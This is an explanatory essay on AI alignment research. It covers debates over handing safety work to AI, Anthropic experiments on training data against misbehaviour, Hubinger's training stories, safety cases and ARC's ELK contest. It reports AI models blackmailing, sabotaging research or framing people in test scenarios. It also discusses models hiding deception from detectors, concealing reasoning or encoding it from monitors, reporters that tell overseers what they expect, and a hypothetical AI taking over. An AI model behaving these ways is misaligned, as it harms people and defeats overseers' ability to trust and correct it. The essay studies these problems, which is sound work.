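In February 2025 a researcher posting as joshc published *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. The post argues that human safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents, which would do most of the remaining work of making more powerful AI safe. Developers have passed the buck once AI agents do most of their company's AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety.

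Yudkowsky asked for a short explanation of the central step, which is how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they should trust. He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, wanted an AI that would honestly say if the foundation's forecast of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. In his example, the foundation can train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. He asked how anyone could use those verdicts to train an AI with better judgment than the judges.

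He accepted that machine learning can often turn the ability to check a solution into the ability to produce one. But he said a model trained on these judges would learn to exploit their mistakes, and so would one trained by his own institute. In the notation above, the judges' errors are systematic, so $\varepsilon$ is large and more contests make things worse.

Some readers disputed the example. One pointed out that the foundation's forecasting report, by Ajeya Cotra, had given a 15% chance of such AI before 2036, so giving a single date made the foundation look more wrong than it was. Another replied that Cotra had since raised the probability of early dates about fivefold. Yudkowsky's question still applies whichever reader is right, and the dispute illustrates his point. To label the data, a trainer would have to judge how wrong the foundation had been, and informed readers couldn't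 agree on that.

Yudkowsky had also compared long papers that never explain their central trick to designs for perpetual motion machines. A commenter objected that no law like those of thermodynamics rules out safe AI researchers. In a reply collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't claiming such a law existed, but was "asking what's the plan" for getting behaviour that nobody can verify. He was asking for a training procedure, so showing that the goal is possible doesn't answer him.

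### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

In the first answer, joshc proposed a chain of simulated researchers. Developers would train an AI to imitate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would build and check an AI that imitates him working for six months, and so on, with the period doubling each time. After eight doublings, it would reach 64 years. Each new simulation would differ only slightly from the one that checked it, and joshc hoped that a varied group of simulations could notice and fix one another's faults.

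Commenters found several gaps in the proposal. One argued that many researchers with three months each can't generally do what one researcher can do in six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Another asked what developers should do if they catch a simulation planning to deceive them, since training against the warning sign may only teach it to hide its deception better. joshc suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked. The commenter replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the deception or only the warning sign.

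joshc then explained that the chain was only an illustration and probably a poor way to do it. In practice, joshc expected developers to train agents on tasks with "ground truth reward signals", meaning tasks whose answers somebody can check, that AI generates from internet data. A little fine-tuning with human oversight would follow. A critic called this a much more useful answer and restated it: train the AI on tasks that are easy to check, and hope that its good performance generalises to one that isn't, namely judging whether the next AI is safe. The critic asked why anyone would be justified in trusting this.

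Checkable tasks solve part of the problem because their labels are nearly all correct, so $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and training no longer penalises the truthful rule. But training on them doesn't favour honesty on tasks that can't be checked, so the model's behaviour there depends on its existing tendencies, which joshc didn't mention in the summary.

joshc replied that the restatement was roughly right but put too much weight on the checkable tasks, which would supply mainly skill. The real disagreement was about the last step, the fine-tuning on tasks that are hard to check. There, developers wouldn't train the AI to repeat their current opinions. They would train it to imitate how people improve their opinions, and would look at whether it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans do. If it did, and if it wasn't seriously misaligned, joshc would expect its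 conclusions after long work to be about as good as people would have reached.

Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion is an improvement, because a reader can often see that an essay ignores the evidence without knowing the right answer. Still, the judges in Yudkowsky's contest presumably thought the reassuring essay was well reasoned. If people's idea of good reasoning has a systematic fault, the AI can learn that fault.

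The post also proposes leaving the safety research of 2024 out of an AI's training data and testing whether the AI can rediscover the results. This would measure transfer to difficult research questions while still letting graders compare the AI's answers with known results. It would provide good evidence of the AI's ability, but less evidence of whether the AI would honestly report an unwelcome result when no answer key exists.

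One commenter thought the post should state that it doesn't explain how to test whether an AI really tries hard on long, confusing tasks that are difficult to check. joshc agreed that it would have been clearer to separate the claim that the AI looks good in tests from the claim that it will still behave well on the work it takes over.

The post had argued that it would be odd for an AI's behaviour to change wildly at that point unless the AI had been faking. Another commenter gave the example of a well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and makes terrible decisions. The musician was never faking niceness, but being nice in everyday life doesn't include every skill the new job needs. joshc replied that developers would have to establish the AI's skill separately, and that the AI would mostly follow instructions and wouldn't need to reason about new moral problems. The commenter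 pointed out that the AI would make most of the decisions about its successors. Instructions alone probably can't cover so large a role, so even a perfect lie detector couldn't fully show how the AI's behaviour would generalise.

### What Anthropic measured

Neither thread contained an experiment on which data to use. Kutasov and colleagues ran a series of them at Anthropic, in which they further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base model behind one of the two. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In three of these, the model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

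The researchers concluded that Claude misbehaved in these scenarios mostly because of gaps in its earlier safety training. That training was nearly all ordinary chat and had no examples of Claude using tools to act on its own. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about bad AIs, when a scenario was unfamiliar. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

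The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers generated thousands of these and removed every transcript in which it took the bait. They then compared this with other datasets:

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Amount of text (tokens, or word pieces) | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
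| The same kind of scenario, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of replies | Not stated | 19% |

The assistant behaves properly in every example in the second and third rows, so "train it on examples of good behaviour" describes both datasets. Two competent engineers could follow that description and get misbehaviour rates of 15% and 3%. The replies in the dataset with the 3% rate came from a version of the model given extra instructions to think carefully and avoid deception. The researchers deleted those instructions before training, so the new model saw only the replies.

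The advice data looks much less like the tests. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong in an earlier blackout, and suggests acting automatically only where the effects are small and easy to undo. The user makes the decision here, while Claude makes it in the tests. Yet this dataset matched the best result from the test-like scenarios using about one twenty-eighth as much text.

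It also did best on a separate automated audit, where the test-like scenarios hadn't helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer kinds of data. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

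### Who checked the examples

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice dataset. It drafted each question and reply, then reread the reply alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit. The last row of the table shows how much this revision mattered. Without a similar rewrite of the questions, misbehaviour rose only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

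These experiments mildly support joshc's side of the argument. A model that misbehaved in 22% of trials produced training data that reduced its own rate to about 1%, so a flawed judge with a written standard can sometimes train a better-behaved system than itself. But people wrote the standard, and blackmail is clearly wrong. Yudkowsky had asked about essays that the judges can't grade, and the experiments don't include any.

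The researchers also tried selecting replies with the preference model that Anthropic used in its ordinary training, and the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model, like Claude, was bad at judging proper behaviour in such scenarios.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice data worked because it taught reasons as well as actions. So they trained base models on documents that discussed the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, then gave the models ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. These figures cover one test and a different starting point, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. In a related experiment, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

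The model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to reinforcement learning conversations and made the background instructions more varied. None of the tools were useful for the task, but the model improved faster on the tests. Someone working only from an essay would struggle to guess that the training procedure should include a list of unused tools.

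The researchers can't fully explain these effects and warn that other companies may not get the same results. They don't claim that such data would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. Their tests cover a limited number of situations, so even a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### A less optimistic report

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works partly on predicting how training will generalise.

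The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found only that some datasets carry over much further than others. They also saw a narrow effect, in which a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

Lindsey's update is also relevant to joshc's plan to catch deceptive thoughts before handing over the work. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who only read what a model writes may therefore miss more of what it is thinking, and Lindsey's team wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly.

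## Rewriting a proposal as a training story

Readers had to question joshc for several rounds to learn what the AI would train on and why its good behaviour should carry over to work that nobody can check. Hubinger has suggested a format, the training story, in which the author explains both at the start. A training story describes what kind of system training should produce and why the procedure would produce it.

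### Eleven proposals, four criteria

The format grew out of the overview that Hubinger published in 2020, when he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He put the same four questions to each of eleven proposals:

- **Outer alignment:** would people like a model that really tried to do well on the stated loss or reward?
- **Inner alignment:** will the procedure produce a model that tries to do that, and not something else?
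- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the procedure without losing the lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

The last two are there because a plan to build nothing would be safe in itself but would leave the world no better prepared for AI that others build.

The comparison is most useful where two proposals differ in one detail. Both begin with imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with help from a model $M$. Hubinger calls this combination $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Developers train $M$ to imitate the combination, which gives the person a better helper, and repeat. In one proposal, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ also inspects $M$ for signs of deception each time training moves on to a new target. In the other, the inspection is part of the loss. Hubinger describes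 that loss in words, which come to roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=d\big(M,\mathrm{Amp}(M)\big)+\lambda\,\hat p(M)$$

where $d$ measures how far $M$'s answers are from the target, $\hat p(M)$ is the inspector's estimate of the chance that $M$ does something catastrophic, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate counts.

An essay's promise that "a stronger overseer checks the model" could mean either occasional inspections or training the model on the inspector's estimate. With unlimited training data, both procedures should lead to the same behaviour, so they do equally well on outer alignment, but they differ on inner alignment. Occasional inspections may come too late, after the model has become deceptive and started hiding it. Training on the inspector's estimate could steer the model away from deception throughout, but it could also teach the model to pass inspections without being safe.

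Other proposals fit the criteria badly. In microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data, study what it has learned, and leave the decisions to people. Hubinger thinks this probably fails outer alignment, because a perfect predictor might contain dangerous optimisation (an internal search for ways to achieve some aim). But the developers plan to inspect the model for optimisation and stop if they find any, so his judgement applies to a model they would discard.

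### The parts of a training story

By 2021 Hubinger thought the four criteria raised good questions but didn't show what would have to be true for a proposal to work. His new essay divided a training story into a goal (what system the developers want and why it would be good) and a rationale (why the training procedure would produce it). Each has two parts. The last column adapts his example of a network that recognises cats.

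| Part | What the author has to state | Cat recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: specification | How the finished model works inside | It uses visual cues like the ones people use |
| Goal: desirability | Why any model of that kind would be safe and useful | Such cues find cats and involve no plans |
| Rationale: constraints | What every model from this training must satisfy, and why the wanted model can | It must fit the labelled photographs and run on the chosen type of network |
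| Rationale: nudges | Why training would pick this model over others that satisfy the constraints | Human-like cues are the simplest way to fit the photographs |

A critic then judges the goal and the rationale separately, asking of each whether it is safe and whether it is competitive. The two safety questions combine in a simple way. If $G$ is the set of models that meet the goal, and $M$ is the model that training produces, then

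$$\Pr(M\text{ unsafe})\ \le\ \Pr(M\notin G)+\Pr(M\in G\text{ and }M\text{ unsafe})$$

The rationale has to show that the first term on the right is small, and the desirability argument has to show that the second is small. Desirability is a demanding standard because it applies to every model in $G$, including ones the author didn't think of.

Nudges are usually the hardest part to fill in. D'Amour and colleagues found that many different models can satisfy the same constraints, so an author who writes only "the model will fit the training data" has not explained why training should produce the safe one. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky over tiny smiley faces was about a missing nudge.

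A training story can also turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than a list of hopes. The cat story is partly false, since image networks rely on different cues than people do. That mistake does little harm, but a similar one about an AI that runs a laboratory could be serious. Hubinger therefore wanted authors to work out how far the result would miss the goal if one of their assumptions were slightly wrong.

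A participant in a 2022 training programme rewrote several of the eleven proposals as training stories. They found that the plan to reward cooperation and then inspect the agent had no goal specification, because nobody had described an internal mechanism that would keep an agent cooperative outside training. They also couldn't say what kind of network would suit imitative amplification. The model is supposed to inspect models as large as itself but can't take in all their weights at once, so many copies would have to examine different pieces and share summaries.

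### OpenAI's plan of 2022

One LessWrong reader applied the format to OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan. They focused on its most ambitious part, training AI systems to do alignment research, and warned that the plan was "pretty vague" and that OpenAI's actual training story might differ from theirs.

The goal, as the reader reconstructed it, was a language model that does alignment research, has no aims of its own, and is safe because its job is narrow. The rationale was that people, with help from other AI models, would produce a training signal that OpenAI hoped would be "scalable and aligned", and the model would learn from it. Weaker assistants would help develop and test stronger ones.

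The reader found these gaps:

- The plan describes what the assistant should do and not how it would work inside.
- It doesn't explain what the training signal would look like, or why doing well on it would make a model safe.
- A system that can really advance alignment research may not be narrow, particularly if it gradually takes control of the research.
- The plan assumes that each assistant can help align a somewhat stronger one, with no sudden jump in difficulty.

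The reader thought the first complaint might be harsh, since a research assistant is meant to answer questions that people can't yet answer. The complaint would also count against nearly every plan involving a large language model, because nobody can specify the inside of such a model in much detail.

The missing detail about the training signal is more damaging. One engineer could follow the plan by rewarding research that experts find convincing after an AI has explained it, while another could follow it by rewarding only predictions that later experiments confirm. The first signal could train a model to write persuasive nonsense. OpenAI acknowledged that a model able to speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than human-level general AI.

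### Writing out the procedure before attacking it

The researcher Vivek Hebbar set a related exercise that doesn't use Hubinger's headings. Participants choose a proposal and a task for the AI, describe the training process in as much concrete detail as they can, and only then apply objections from Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe.

One writer's task was to solve an open alignment problem so well that Christiano would find no fault. The writer chose externalised reasoning oversight, which aims to make a model think in readable text so that people can check its reasoning. The procedure trains an ordinary language model to solve problems with checkable answers, step by step, at a superhuman level. The model gains reward for steps that lead to a correct answer and loses a little for each extra step. People also rate how much they like the reasoning, and a monitor looks for plans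 to hack or deceive anyone.

The written-out procedure rewards the model for correct answers, short solutions and reasoning that people like. None of these requires the text to be the reasoning the model actually used, a problem that a one-line summary would hide. The writer's footnotes suggest some checks. Another model could paraphrase the text, in case particular words carry a hidden code, or the developers could edit or delete some of it. If the model does as well with the text removed, its actual reasoning must be happening somewhere else.

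The writer still judged the plan hopeless. It relies on the model showing its real thoughts, on its aims surviving the training that makes it superhuman, and on a much weaker monitor catching it. In Hubinger's terms, the plan is missing the nudges, because it doesn't explain why training would produce a safe model instead of one that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. The worry about hidden thoughts has held up fairly well, given what Lindsey reported about Claude Mythos 5.2.

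The writer then applied the same verdict to every specific proposal for training human-level AI that they had heard of. One worked example can't support a claim that broad, and the writer admitted that the text didn't fully justify some of its claims, including its title.

### An author supplies the story

Authors have rarely written training stories for their own proposals. The alignment researcher Alex Turner wrote one after being told that he criticised outer and inner alignment in much more detail than he described any alternative. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) asks how to train an AI that makes lots of diamonds, a goal he chose to avoid the complexity of human values. The AI in the story eventually takes over the world and kills everyone, but the training counts as a success if the AI still wants diamonds.

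Turner uses shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of "shards". A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. His procedure has five main steps:

1. Pre-train a model on a large mixture of data, so that it acquires the concept of a diamond.
2. Train it to imitate people moving around simulated places, some of them heading for diamonds, and transfer it to a robot.
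3. Reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny objects that aren't diamonds.
4. Put a diamond at the end of harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess.
5. Offer it either two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average.

The main influence is that the model already has the concept of a diamond when the rewards begin, so linking "approach" to that concept is a simple change that earns reward. The AI doesn't yet know about its training, so it can't be faking an interest in diamonds. Once it does understand, it will protect that interest, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

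Turner warns that he made up many of the details and that many will be wrong. He also lists open questions, such as how to make sure the diamond shard forms and whether an AI that thinks it is a robot will keep its values after discovering that it runs on a server farm.

### Would training produce that motive?

Byrnes had to ask Silver and Sutton what their reward function was. Turner had stated his, and most of his critics argued about what an AI would learn from it.

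The researcher John Wentworth immediately noticed that the agent is rewarded for being near diamonds but never for making them. An agent trained this way might never think of making any, or might dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the agent for causing more diamond to exist. Turner agreed that developers could add such training but expected the agent to start making diamonds anyway. Wentworth's change would take little effort and seems clearly better, and he could suggest it only because the proposal specified the reward.

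Wentworth's main objection concerned mistakes in the labels. If trainers sometimes reward the agent for approaching a convincing fake, then "go to whatever looks like a diamond" fits the feedback better than "go to diamonds". Turner replied that a few mistakes would do little harm, and gave examples in which the trainers forget to reward the agent for a real diamond. Wentworth pointed out that mistakes like these are harmless, and that the dangerous ones reward the agent for something the trainers don't want.

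How much damage such mistakes do depends on how training divides influence between competing rules. Suppose the trainers wrongly reward the agent for approaching $k$ fakes and correctly penalise it for approaching $m$ others. If a rule's influence doubles each time it fits the feedback better than its rival, the two rules end up in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{influence of "looks like a diamond"}}{\text{influence of "diamond"}}=2^{\,k-m}$$

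With 15 fakes rewarded and 5 penalised, the wrong rule has about a thousand times the influence of the right one. This example is invented, but Wentworth expected roughly this kind of growth. Turner expected the harm to grow smoothly with the share of mistakes, so a few errors in several hundred labels would leave the agent with a slight preference for fakes. Wentworth later said his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because long training on varied data could have the same effect. Turner became a little more worried but didn't concede.

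Nate Soares of MIRI called the proposal "admirably-concrete" but doubted that it would work. He argued that an AI rewarded for reaching diamonds would learn to walk towards them but not learn to think. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but they would also reward other aims, such as understanding the world, and the AI would pick up related aims, such as an interest in glittering things. When it reflected on its conflicting aims, small details of how it resolved the conflicts would determine which aims survived.

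Turner answered that his story already included chess and mazes to make the AI think, and that other aims could exist alongside the main one. He argued that an AI that chooses mostly by counting diamonds would not choose new values that lead to fewer diamonds. This reply works if the diamond shard controls the AI's decisions when it starts to reflect, which Soares doubted. A commenter strengthened Soares's point by noting that the parts of the AI that plan will also do the reflecting, so aims tied to planning, such as seeking power, have an advantage. The AI's interest in diamonds might then resemble a person's urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would count among their deepest values. This worry is fair because Turner's own story gives the AI a power-seeking shard that is active in most situations.

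Soares also compared the proposal with MIRI's original problem of getting an AI to definitely maximise one simple thing, which was posed as a way of learning how to aim a mind at a target. Turner had written that an AI that merely makes a lot of diamonds would be enough.

Another commenter pointed out that most of the story depends on the assumption that what the network learns first shapes what it learns later. Otherwise, the early diamond shard has no special advantage. The commenter suspected that this effect shrinks in very large networks, and thought it would be too good to be true if the effect were exactly what alignment needs. Turner didn't think this was a reason to expect failure. He thought researchers could study the question in existing networks, along with his own questions about how the diamond concept and the diamond shard form.

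*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, a post from January 2023, considers what the same approach would still have to specify if the target were human values. Someone would have to choose whom the AI should be kind to in training, over what period, and how to reward its choices in ethical dilemmas. Tasks that are too simple won't involve people at all, while tasks that are too hard may teach crude shortcuts, as when a beginner plays a champion chess program and gets a reward for each captured piece. The AI also has to start reflecting late enough that it doesn't fix simple goals in place, but before it learns to exploit the reward. Turner replied that he had raised most of this himself and that values might form so reliably that most choices would work. The post's author asked how anyone would know that.

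Wentworth speculated that Turner's choice of harmless examples was a sign of motivated reasoning, and Turner responded with a moderation warning. A reader who had planned to list older arguments that the post ignored then said they probably no longer would. Turner later called the warning too harsh and withdrew it.

### What the format can't do

An author or critic can fill in every heading with guesses. In the recast version of OpenAI's plan, the entry under "constraints" describes how people would produce the training signal, but it doesn't explain why a safe research assistant would be among the models that score well, which the heading requires. Turner also guessed at details, but he labelled them as guesses, and they were definite enough for Wentworth to correct.

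A critic who rewrites a proposal as a training story may misrepresent what its author meant. Hubinger warned that supporters of the eleven proposals might not endorse his versions of them. The writer who criticised externalised reasoning admitted that the original proposal assumed trustworthy tests, which the written-out procedure didn't include. Such tests might have caught some of the failures the writer described. A critic can reduce this risk by asking the author to correct the story before criticising it.

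The format also leaves out plans that involve no training, and plans that rely on testing a model's behaviour without explaining how it works inside. Hubinger suggested that even ordinary machine-learning papers might include a training story, but this hasn't become standard practice. Many uses of the format are study notes or exercises by people learning it. One later writer merged the format with the 2020 criteria into a long table of questions, and was still adding missing rows in September 2026.

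### Safety cases

Companies and regulators need an argument about a particular system when they decide whether to train or release it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and discusses four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

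A training story mainly supports the argument from trustworthiness. The other arguments in a safety case can succeed without knowledge of the model's goals, so a safety case can cover plans that Hubinger's format excludes. For example, a developer who can show that a model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe doesn't need to explain its goals, although this argument won't hold for a later model that has those skills.

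Researchers have also begun to write safety cases for training methods. One from 2025 covers debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Such a case has to connect claims about the training procedure to claims about the finished system, and then to how people will use it.

The critic rejected externalised reasoning oversight because it gave no reason to expect a safe model. The proposal looks better when its supporters present it as a control measure. A developer would then have to show that the monitor catches dangerous plans often enough, which testers can measure by giving the model harmful tasks. But if the model can carry out such a task without writing down its plan, the developer needs a different control measure or a reason to trust the model.

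## Searching for counterexamples: the prize for eliciting latent knowledge

A training story can be complete and still be false, so somebody has to look for a situation in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano led, made that search its main research method, and in 2022 it paid outsiders to join in. ARC wanted a way to train a model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained this problem, known as ELK, with a story about a diamond.

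### The guarded vault

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owner to operate. A model called the predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video the second model rates highly, and carries them out.

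Some of those actions stop a thief, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but a system that plans well enough might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues thought the predictor itself was a better source of information, since it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering internally.

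The developer therefore adds a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in words. People can't write reliable answers about plans they don't understand, so the first training strategy uses easier cases. In these, a weak AI runs the vault in ways people can fully follow, and the developer trains the reporter to match their answers. The developer hopes that the reporter's answers will still be true when a stronger AI runs the vault.

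### Two reporters with the same loss

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Situation | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
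|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| Later: the thief takes it and the camera shows a fake image | Yes | No | Yes |

Let $t(x)$ be the true answer in situation $x$, and $b(x)$ the answer a person would believe. People write the labels, so each label $y_i$ equals $b(x_i)$. The developer uses only situations that people understand, so $b(x_i)$ also equals $t(x_i)$. If the predictor knows the truth in all of them, the two reporters have the same training loss:

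$$\sum_i \ell\big(t(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_i \ell\big(b(x_i),y_i\big)$$

More examples of the same kind favour neither side, but any mistake that people share would favour the simulator, as with the million volunteers.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued over the same kind of ambiguity. But Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces belonged to one of many groupings that happened to fit the labels. The human simulator fits the labels because it copies the process that produced them, which makes it a more plausible result of training.

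### Builder and breaker

Christiano had described his way of working earlier, in *My research methodology*. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The ELK report presents this as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions.
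3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the case is impossible or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new case, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases don't count, so the players don't have to argue at length about what knowledge is.

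The game also provides a practical way to decide how much detail a proposal needs. The builder may start with a vague idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that is difficult, the builder adds detail, which makes the idea easier to attack. Either side can leave something vague as long as they could make it precise on request, much as a mathematician leaves out routine steps of a proof.

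Adding detail can expose a critic's mistake too. In one of Christiano's failure stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, and reads its predictions off the simulated computer that stores its data. Looking more closely, he found this impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. He then replaced the atoms with a simpler model that was still alien to people, and the objection still held.

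### One strategy through a full round

In the report, the builder first tries to collect better data. A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that people might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will answer wrongly. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter makes no mistakes in training but misses an attack that uses a fact about transistors no person knows.

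After two more attempts of this kind, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data wouldn't be enough. They looked for a penalty that would favour the translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

The simplest candidate penalises complexity. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training will favour the translator if it is less complex. The builder has good reason to expect that it is, because the simulator must contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The builder can shorten the dictionary by training a separate reporter for each narrow question, such as where the diamonds are.

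The breaker's test case is a very large predictor that represents the world in unfamiliar terms. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think, but the translator grows. To count the people in a room, the translator may have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies, and finally to people. As an invented example, suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to describe and the translator takes 300,000 for each layer. The penalty then favours the translator up to three layers, and the simulator from four.

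The builder could object that physics doesn't have endless layers. Christiano and colleagues concede this and call the example unrealistic, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. They therefore count the round as a win for the breaker. The builder then tries other penalties:

| What the builder penalises | Why this might favour the translator | The breaker's reply |
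|---|---|---|
| Computing time | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | If human reasoning about the training questions is easy, simulating it may still be faster than searching a huge predictor |
| Use of results from late in the predictor's calculation | The simulator needs the finished video, but the translator needs only the events | A thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, so the reporter can tell what people will believe before it knows the truth |
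| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and talk nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers about similar situations | The simulator reports only visible tampering | A reporter can learn which answers will look consistent |

The replies vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the computing-time penalty work, and they called their argument against the consistency penalty far from watertight. A strategy that loses a round may therefore still be worth trying.

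### The contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample published so far, even if it didn't solve the problem and the breaker could defeat it with a new counterexample. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

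ARC summarised its existing counterexamples as nine features of a hard case. For example, translation can take any amount of computing, and after tampering there may be no action that would reveal that anything is wrong. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible or incompatible.

Authors could submit a vague idea if they also supplied a new counterexample that defeated every idea of that kind. Otherwise they had to describe the idea precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it. They could send a rough outline first to learn whether it was likely to qualify. Forum critics rarely state in advance which objections an author must answer, and even more rarely give authors credit for finding flaws in their own ideas.

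Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. He had little technical training and estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on entries that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. According to ARC's final figures in *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000.

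### Why two "stub" proposals failed

A reader commenting on *Prizes for ELK proposals* posted two ideas and called them "hand-wavy" stubs. ARC had already said privately that its existing counterexamples covered both, and the reader wanted to know why.

The first idea was to reward the predictor for using human concepts, so that people could follow what information it held. The training loss would include a bonus if researchers who examined the network found it easy to understand, with parts that corresponded to diamonds, thieves and sensors.

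One reply was that this would make the predictor worse. The best predictor might think in ways nobody understands, so a developer who insisted on human concepts could lose to one who didn't. The reader asked why the same objection didn't defeat every entry, since all the penalties push training away from something simple and fast. The answer was that the penalties apply only to the reporter. If training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes about 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120. Restricting the predictor could add far more, or make its predictions worse no matter how much compute the developer used.

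The ELK report requires a solution to use only slightly more computation than ordinary training, but an attentive reader hadn't realised that this nearly rules out changes to the predictor. Asking about a rejected idea made this rule clearer than the instructions had.

Another reply was to ask what the bonus would measure. If it rewarded a network for containing interesting things, training would produce parts that looked interesting but did nothing. If it relied on the researchers' judgment, the idea would work only if they invented a good way to understand networks. That was the hardest part of the problem, and the stub left it to imaginary researchers, so the breaker could suppose that they failed.

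The second idea was to make the AI build a much smaller model that had to do the same job, in the hope that imitating a person would be harder for a small model than translating. Someone who had answered the first question was unsure about this one and put off answering it.

### Sorting entries by what defeats them

ARC had underestimated how many people would have the same ideas. Its results post groups about 90% of the entries into a handful of families and gives the counterexamples that defeat each one. Entrants could therefore learn what was wrong with their proposals without individual reviews.

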